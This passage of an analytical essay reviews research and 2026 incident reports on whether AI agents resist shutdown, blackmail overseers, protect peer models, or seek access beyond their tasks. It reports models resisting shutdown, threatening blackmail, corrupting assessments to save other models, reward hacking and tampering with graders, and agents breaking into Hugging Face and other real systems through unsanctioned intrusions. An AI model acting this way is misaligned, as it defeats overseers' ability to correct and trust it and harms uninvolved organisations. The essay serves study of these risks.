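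*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, also from Palisade Research, tested a language model that steered a robot dog on patrol around a room with a large red shutdown button. After seeing somebody press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten trials, the true rate for the real robot could be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Explicitly instructing the model to allow the shutdown made resistance in simulation less common but did not end it.

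In all these runs, the shutdown came while the model still had work to do, as on the coffee robot's first morning. The rates alone don't show which of the three causes was responsible, because a model could have produced them by reasoning about its task, by pushing past obstacles as it had learned to do in training, or by imitating a frightened character.

### Whether the instructions were ambiguous

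Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar environment and varied the instructions and the timing. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step after the notice was the request that triggered the shutdown. They ran each condition 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the prompt says | When the shutdown comes | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|---|
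| Nothing about a shutdown | During the task | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | During the task | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | During the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | During the task | 100% |
| The original instructions | After the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

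A model failed the strict measure in the first row even if it only tried to hand in its answers early or save its results, so Gemini's 7% doesn't mean that it resisted the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Some models stopped acting altogether, treating that as the way to accept a shutdown, so the clearer prompt explained what to do.

The last row is the closest match in these experiments to the coffee robot's second morning. Once the problems were finished, staying on no longer helped, and Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. Its true rate of resistance in this condition is therefore probably below about 0.3%. Both o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. If the models had a strong attachment to staying on, whether from training or from fiction, it should have shown up here at least occasionally. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the models could still have a mild preference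 for self-preservation that is outweighed by their tendency to follow instructions.

Gemini's written reasoning also contained signs that it recognised a test. Among the runs in which it failed to comply, the reasoning included speculation that the notice might be part of the challenge in 33% of runs without advance warning in the prompt and 89% of runs with it. In the discussion below the DeepMind post, one of the investigators compared the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early. Most players, the investigator argued, would assume that they had found the real puzzle. A reader found the models' behaviour stranger than that, likening it to hiding your pen during a quiz after the teacher has said to let anyone who asks take it.

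Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive. But ambiguity and an incentive to complete the task are not really competing explanations. Even if Gemini is told that shutdown comes first, it still can't finish the problems while it is off. The instruction works like the penalty for tampering in the earlier coffee calculation, which reversed the robot's choice without removing what it stood to gain from tampering. An ambiguous prompt leaves out the penalty, so the gain from resisting determines the choice.

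The same discussion includes an argument about whether this counts as instrumental convergence. A critic said that a model that acts to avoid a shutdown because it would prevent the model from finishing its task is following exactly the reasoning that people have worried about for decades. Explicit instructions might suppress each unwanted step, but he doubted that people could list all the steps in advance. One of the investigators replied by distinguishing *narrow* convergence, in which a model resists because of its current task, from *general* convergence, in which training gives a model a lasting tendency to preserve itself. He thought that narrow convergence explained all the results.

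The critic thought it hardly mattered whether a system has a lasting drive to stay on or works out in each session that it should, because it will behave much the same either way. The investigator thought the difference mattered a great deal, because if people can set a system's goals in plain words, they can also tell it that allowing shutdown always takes priority. By Bostrom's definition, the critic is right that self-preservation for the sake of a single job is instrumental convergence, since the thesis doesn't require a goal to last beyond that job. The investigator has the better argument about how to prevent it, as long as the instruction works.

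Clearer instructions don't always stop models from resisting shutdown. Palisade tried several clearer prompts, and OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that in a later round of tests, which included GPT-5 and Grok 4, stronger wording lowered resistance but often failed to eliminate it. Palisade concluded that ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation" (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2025).

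Google DeepMind tested Palisade's prompts in its own environment and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. BlueDot's replication supports this, since wording modelled on DeepMind's reduced o4-mini's resistance from about 15% to zero in 100 runs. Yet few people would find Palisade's strongest prompt unclear, as it says that shutdown takes priority over everything else. A model that sometimes carries on after reading it is probably giving too much weight to finishing the task.

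One reader of Palisade's post suggested a possible source of that weight. Developers train reasoning models on problems that a program can mark automatically, and the reader thought the models behave as if a hidden grader would still mark them on the task. He rewrote the prompt so that, once a shutdown notice arrived, the model could earn points only by allowing the shutdown, and then added a warning that the model would never run again. Such a warning had substantially increased resistance in every model in Palisade's tests, but it made no appreciable difference with the new scoring. Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the warning as fiction.

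Palisade's researchers also doubt that a survival drive explains most of what they saw, so they and Rajamanoharan and Nanda disagree mainly about how far clearer wording solves the problem. Together, their results are evidence against a strong, lasting wish to survive and for something tied to the task. The results can't show whether the cause is reasoning about the task or a trained habit of pushing past obstacles, because in either case the resistance to shutdown would end once the problems were finished.

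### Models facing replacement

In the version of Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 inferred from a company's fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of Anthropic's report. In those passages, Anthropic says that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to do harm, such as blackmail or corporate espionage, when they had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals. Anthropic attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. At the time, it knew of no such case in real use.

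One condition comes close to the test that is needed. Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and removed any conflict with the company's aims, leaving only the threat of replacement. According to the emails, the new system had the same goals and did the job better. A machine whose only goal was the company's work should have had no reason to resist, just as a robot whose goal is for somebody to get a coffee loses nothing if a better robot takes over. Most models still resorted to blackmail, according to a passage from the report that a reader quotes in the DeepMind discussion.

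This counts against a task-completion incentive as the only cause. Some models immediately made statements such as "Self-preservation is critical" or invented rules that allowed them to protect themselves, as one would expect from training or from copied human writing. But others doubted that the new system had the same goals. Omohundro predicted something similar when he argued that a system can be surer of its own commitment to a goal than of anyone else's. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up. The condition can't distinguish between these causes, or between a trained preference and a copied one.

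Critics object that the scenario is contrived, and it does resemble the plot of a thriller. Within a few emails, the model learns of a threat to itself, a guilty secret and a deadline. A model that responds with blackmail may be reproducing a familiar plot. Anthropic's later view that fiction about evil AI was mainly to blame is more consistent with this criticism than with the original description of the behavior as strategic reasoning.

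Test recognition is a less convincing explanation. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* notes that Anthropic's models showed more self-preservation when they wrote in their reasoning that the situation was real than when they wrote that it was a test. If the models had only been playing along with what they recognized as a test, one would expect the opposite. However, a model's stated belief is weak evidence that it holds that belief, and the runs in which the models called the situation real may have differed in other ways.

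Claude Opus 4 also behaved very differently in the two best-known experiments. It blackmailed an executive in Anthropic's scenario but never resisted shutdown in Palisade's, even though staying on would have helped it finish its task. Nobody could have predicted either result from the other, so it makes little sense to speak of a single rate at which a model resists shutdown.

Some of the variation comes from how strongly a prompt emphasises the goal. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Google DeepMind research published in March 2026 suggested earlier cases of blackmail and similar behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such language, the risk of scheming or sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing, and businesses almost never use such language.

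*SchemeArena* (2026) supports the same conclusion, although it tested older models. It separately varied whether models had an explicit long-term goal and whether they faced outside pressure. With the goal, the four models schemed in 74% to 81% of cases, and adding pressure made little difference. Some scheming also occurred without a goal or pressure.

A task-completion incentive would explain why goals matter so much, because a model gains more by protecting its success when success counts for more. In the coffee case, doubling the value of the coffee outweighed the penalty for tampering. But a prompt that tells a model to pursue one aim above all else also suggests a character for it to play, and may seem to give it permission to break rules. Neither study can separate the effect of these cues from the effect of a stronger incentive.

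*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies replacement without a dramatic scenario. It has models choose between a deployed system and a proposed replacement, and measures how often self-preservation distorts the choice. A consistent model would score 0%, but most scored well above this. One Sonnet model scored 3.5% and still did well on a difficult science test, so a capable model need not show much of this bias.

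The bias was strongest when the replacement was only slightly better. Models in the role of the deployed system then often invented reasons to reject it, such as switching costs or their own proven reliability. A simple incentive to complete the task can't explain the bias, since a better replacement would do the work better. People sometimes give similar reasons when a slightly better candidate applies for their job, so human writing could explain it. Training could too, and the benchmark doesn't show which did. The benchmark also measures only what models recommend, so it doesn't show what they would do to stay in place.

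### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models sometimes protect one another. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each had to assess another model's work or manage its files, and doing the job honestly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The tested model learned of its past dealings with the other from documents it read during the task, and nobody asked it to protect the other. All eight did so in at least some runs, for example by introducing errors into their assessments.

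The rates were highest for models with a history of cooperation. Kahn reports that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing tasks that would lead to a shutdown, calling them unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. Some models pretended to grade honestly when they thought people were watching and cheated when they thought nobody was, so tests might miss much of this behaviour if the models know they are being monitored.

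Protecting the other model made the assigned work worse, so an incentive to complete the task can't be the cause here. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts contained no language stressing the importance of the task, so DeepMind's explanation for the earlier results doesn't apply either. Her team lists four possible explanations: role-play, patterns from training data, an idea of harm learned in safety training and applied too broadly, and a genuine wish to preserve others. Claude Haiku 4.5's talk of ethics and appeals fits the third well, but the experiment can't rule out the others.

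The presence of another model also changed how the models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro prevented it in about 1% of trials when alone and in 31% when another model was present. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a larger effect in a separate experiment with four models. Self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash.

The assigned task doesn't explain a jump of that size. In Song's study, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were shut down, the other model would "lose its partner". Survival here is arguably instrumental to the other model's welfare, but nobody had assigned that welfare as a goal. The behavior seems more likely to come from a sense of loyalty picked up from stories about people than from any calculation about grading. Song's team also ran some scenarios in software that companies use to build real agents,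 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the other model to a different server. The software was realistic, but the story was still invented, so role-play remains a possible cause.

### How resistance changes during training

If training on tasks teaches models to seek survival and resources, the tendency should grow with more training. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tests whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals than other models. It introduces InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks about evading shutdown, self-copying, deceiving people and similar behaviour.

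Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the same tasks to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. Its developers trained it first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Another language model judged whether each response showed the behaviour being studied.

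| Stage of training | Responses that showed the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate almost doubled, then fell to less than half its starting value. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 35.5% after training on example answers to 22.4% at the end, though the researchers did not test the stages in between. These results are evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always means more power-seeking. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a program which only checks sums gives a model little reason to acquire resources or protect itself.

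There are two reasons to treat these results with caution. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of responses on average, and on just 55% at the peak. The researchers also capped each response at 1,024, presumably tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Reinforcement learning often makes models reason at greater length. If that happened here, more of the later responses may have been cut off before the model reached a plan, which would have lowered the rate even if the model's underlying tendencies had not changed.

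The tasks contain heavy hints. In one, the model is put in charge of a climate conference that some sceptics plan to attend, then asked for "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". In another, it is told that the boss cares only about results and may replace it. A model that answers the first question with something underhand has arguably done what the prompt asked, so the benchmark can't separate reasoning about a goal from compliance or role-play. Alparslan and colleagues can say, however, that training changes the model's behaviour a great deal on the same questions.

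*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), by Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami, looks for self-preservation in a simulated world modelled on Sugarscape. In the original Sugarscape, a classic computer simulation, simple agents move around a grid gathering sugar and die if they run out. Because resources matter at every step, this kind of world is well suited to studying survival but poorly suited to separating the three causes. An agent that hoards sugar might be reasoning about what it needs, or it might have recognised a survival game and be playing it in the usual way.

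### Changing how useful a forbidden step is

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports the experiment that best fits the criteria. The researchers gave ten models seven office-style jobs, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or finishing an analysis before a computer was due to be retired. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without approval. They put the rules and the temptation in files and logs that the model could find for itself, and the prompt gave no hint about the shortcut.

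The researchers ran every job in eight versions, three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The table shows six of the versions, with 210 runs each. The counts in the four middle rows are calculated from the percentage-point differences that the researchers report.

| Is the shortcut allowed? | Other conditions | Runs with the shortcut |
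|---|---|---|
| No | Official procedure works | 4 |
| No | The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| The rules are vague | Official procedure works | 14 |
| Yes | Shortcut is useful | 17 |
| Yes | Shortcut is useless | 1 |
| No | Official procedure is blocked | 37 |

The two versions in which the rules allow the shortcut come closest to the coffee robot's two mornings, because they differ only in whether the shortcut is useful. The models took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. Habit or playing a part wouldn't obviously explain that gap. But the models broke no rule in either version, so the comparison shows that models respond to usefulness but doesn't show that they defy people because of it.

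The versions with a forbidden shortcut provide that evidence. Models broke the rule in 4 runs when the official procedure worked and in 37 when it was blocked. Vague rules had a smaller effect, so ambiguity matters here too but can't explain the largest difference. Even with the official procedure blocked, the models didn't take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs, which usually meant leaving the job unfinished.

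Raising the stakes made no difference, perhaps because the official procedure nearly always worked. Across the versions in which it was open, models completed the job in 98.9% of valid runs. The shortcut could therefore add almost nothing to their chances, so a more valuable result would make it only slightly more tempting. A fairer test would raise the stakes when the official route is blocked.

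Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also checked for rival explanations. On review, they confirmed 83 cases in which a model took a shortcut for the sake of the task. In 74 of them, the model had tried the official route first, which a model playing a villain would be unlikely to do. They found only 11 runs in which a model clearly mentioned that it might be in a test, and it behaved well in ten of them. One Gemini model wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." But models may recognise a test without mentioning it.

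An incentive to complete the task explains these results better than copied fear or a built-in wish to survive, at least for this kind of rule-breaking. The models may have worked out the value of the shortcut each time, or they may have learned in training to get round obstacles. Either would produce more shortcuts when the official route is blocked, so the results don't show which happened. Only some of the jobs involved a shutdown, and in the budget job the models were trying to get resources. The evidence therefore covers more than self-preservation, but the overall figures are weak evidence about shutdown in particular.

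Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. When the official route was blocked in the budget job, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. All ten models had the same incentives to cheat, so the difference must come from the models themselves, most likely from how their developers trained them.

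Small changes to the job also reduced rule-breaking. A follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three jobs with the most rule-breaking, with the official route blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did an approved way to report the blocked route when they couldn't finish the job. Most of the remaining cases came from the budget job, where the models could still use another team's credits to solve the problem at once.

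## Unauthorized actions by AI agents during ordinary tasks in 2026

In the experiment with office jobs, models broke the rules mostly when the official procedure was blocked. In the summer of 2026, agents whose tasks were blocked also broke rules on real computer systems, and hundreds of them broke into a company's systems.

The main cases come from cybersecurity tests, which are imperfect evidence about ordinary tasks because testers have already asked the agent to break into a practice target. In each case, it matters what the agent's task was, what access it gained, whether that access served the task, and whether the agent acted to keep itself running.

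### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI restarted its experiments with ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use one particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Under the instructions, getting the flag any other way counted as a failure. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work so that it could measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in separate environments that were supposed to be closed to the internet.

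Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report of August 2026 that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass, and on 8 July some began leaving one another messages in a software service they all shared.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

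Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the exercise. They could have submitted it and passed, but they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed a grader would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, but the agents spent the following days trying to defeat it by tampering with the practice targets, the grading and their own records.

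On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The next day the agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained administrator access to a connected group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

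Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and METR could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, after other agents had broken into OpenAI's own research systems and set off an alert.

### What the agents wanted from the attack

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the reasons for joining that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

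| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents focused mainly on the scorer, and about 30 focused mainly on solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The disagreement matters little here, because an agent would seek either one in order to pass. METR's figures are rough. METR had no time to check the sorting in detail, and one of the two models that took part in the attack did the sorting.

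The access doesn't seem to have helped any agent pass the test. Many agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face could help and hoped to find something useful. Some thought its machines might host part of the test, but those that looked into this found no connection. The attack was still instrumental because the agents thought it might help with the task, just as a coffee robot that disables the wrong switch still does so in order to get the coffee.

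METR's later evidence contradicts Fortune's (2026) July report that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking". Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that the user had authorised only the "target server, not HF infra". Another also acknowledged this but carried on, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, calling it social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. But METR found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none alerted one. The agents evidently had some values that counted against the attack, but those values rarely changed what they did. The fifth premise in the argument for instrumental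 convergence concerns such values.

### Breaches in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The models' task was to find a flag on a simulated network. They were told in the prompt they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open.

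In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on, twice because it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into another company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

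In the remaining run, one instrumental goal led to another. Claude Mythos 5 tried to publish a malicious software package that it expected its fictional target to install. Publishing required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. The model tried several ways to get money for one, but all of them failed. It then found an email provider that didn't require a phone number and went back to publishing the package, which ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it.

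The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, gave its agents internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a simulated hacking challenge. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

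Most of the actions came from a sustained effort by one agent. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI says the agent did this to complete its task, and AISI has found no resulting harm outside the test. It can't yet say when the agent understood that the people it was dealing with were real.

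### Whether the tests were to blame

Faulty tests contributed to all of these incidents. In ExploitGym, the 198 tasks that no model has solved make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Time may explain part of this gap, because OpenAI found that agents given more time to work were more likely to reach the board.

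An impossible task explains why an agent looks for another route, but not why it takes one it knows is forbidden. The agent could instead report that the task can't be done, as GPT-5.5 did in the office experiment. AISI also found that some of its agents went beyond what they were allowed to do even though they had the instructions to solve the challenge properly.

The faulty set-up is a better explanation of Anthropic's cases. A model that believes it is in a sealed simulation has little reason to treat a company it finds there as real. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. But Anthropic is judging its own product, and its explanation fits Opus 4.7 least well, because that model continued after it had recognised that a system was real.

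Another possibility is that the agents took a hacking assignment too far. An agent that spends days breaking into one machine may treat the next as more of the same work. This probably made the attacks more likely, but OpenAI's report describes similar behaviour in training tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open without the internet. It tried and failed to reach them by breaking through the shared software service. A few days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note on that service asking others to upload it. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time. The website gave it no way to do this, so it took control of the underlying computer and changed the time.

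These were ordinary tasks, and in each case the agent sought access or help because it couldn't finish without it. They are closer to the coffee robot than anything in ExploitGym. OpenAI picked out these few examples while looking for the origins of the incident, so they don't show how often agents behave this way at work.

OpenAI's main explanation is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as its designers meant. The agent that changed the time on the post received a reward for it, and so did one that copied a hidden program it was supposed to recreate. In one of the research model's training runs, the model tried to probe systems outside the task more often as training went on. This fits the suggestion by Palisade's researchers that reinforcement learning may teach models to get round obstacles.

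Reward hacking and instrumental reasoning are compatible explanations of the agents' actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", while the technical report calls them a by-product of trying to solve the tests. Both descriptions are right if the agents were only trying to pass. OpenAI wanted to learn how well they could exploit a particular weakness, and breaking into Hugging Face was useless for that. Learning how the scorer worked, however, was a sensible intermediate step for an agent trying only to pass.

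The evidence can't show how much of this behaviour the agents reasoned out afresh and how much was habit. Their written reasoning contains plenty of means-to-an-end thinking, but training had already rewarded similar behaviour. The behaviour also depended heavily on the set-up. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents with the instructions and software that its customers use attacked systems outside the task less than 1% as often as agents without them. Either habit or an incentive to complete the task could produce that difference, as long as the instructions gave the model something else to weigh against passing.

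### Whether the agents tried to keep themselves running

The reports contain little evidence of self-preservation and considerable evidence against it. Anthropic says none of its models copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape, and AISI says none of its agents tried to break out of the test environment. The main findings on the Hugging Face attack include no case of an agent resisting shutdown.

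Some of the ExploitGym agents knowingly risked ending their own runs. The group wanted to try experiments that could crash an agent for good or leave it unable to finish its task, so some agents recruited others to run them. One volunteer had to accept "permadeath". Another had a very large budget of working time left but concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Many of these volunteers thought they had already failed, because they had seen a flag obtained the wrong way and believed the grader would disqualify them for it. A task-completion incentive should work this way, since an agent that values its run only as a means to passing loses nothing by ending a run that can't pass. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would have had a reason to refuse. The closest case to a refusal was an agent that delayed its experiment and wrote that its "gut says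 don’t throw away" its remaining budget. It then decided to go ahead, although METR could not confirm that it did.

The agents also saved notes so they would not lose their work if their environments reset, and they built tools to predict the resets. Some of them were trying to cause resets, because a reset might load an easier target or wipe part of their records. Their actions were therefore not always self-preservation, though they look like it.

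The agents' willingness to help one another is harder to explain, because an agent gained nothing for its own task when another passed. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time left, and others set up programs to send the group information about the grading after their own runs had ended. Bostrom pointed out that a program that can be copied need not care about any particular copy, but this fits the agents' behaviour only if they cared about passing in general, which nobody had asked them to do. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, though METR did not investigate this.

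All of this is weaker evidence against self-preservation than a shutdown experiment would be. Nobody tested how the agents responded to warnings of a shutdown. Self-preservation was not among the questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed to investigate, and METR relied on AI analysts that it found unreliable.

### Access for a task and a lasting pursuit of power

The agents gained power in the sense used here, since administrator access lets an agent do many different things. Two-thirds of METR's sample sought shared infrastructure or credentials, and some agents wrote about gaining general capabilities for the group. This is the convergence on resources that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, at least while a task is under way.

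An agent with a lasting pursuit of power would also seek access that doesn't help with its task, or keep its access once the task is over. Mythos 5, by contrast, stopped looking for money as soon as it found a free email provider. The coordinator that hoped to find the ExploitGym targets on Hugging Face's machines seems to have lost interest in the attack when other agents found no connection. But most of the ExploitGym evidence can't settle the question, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so nobody saw what it would do with its access afterward.

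Access can also outlast the agents that gained it. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the shared software service. None of these agents needed a goal that lasted longer than its own run. If many short-lived agents leave what they find where later ones can use it, the group can accumulate a lot of power, even though each agent seeks it only for its own task.
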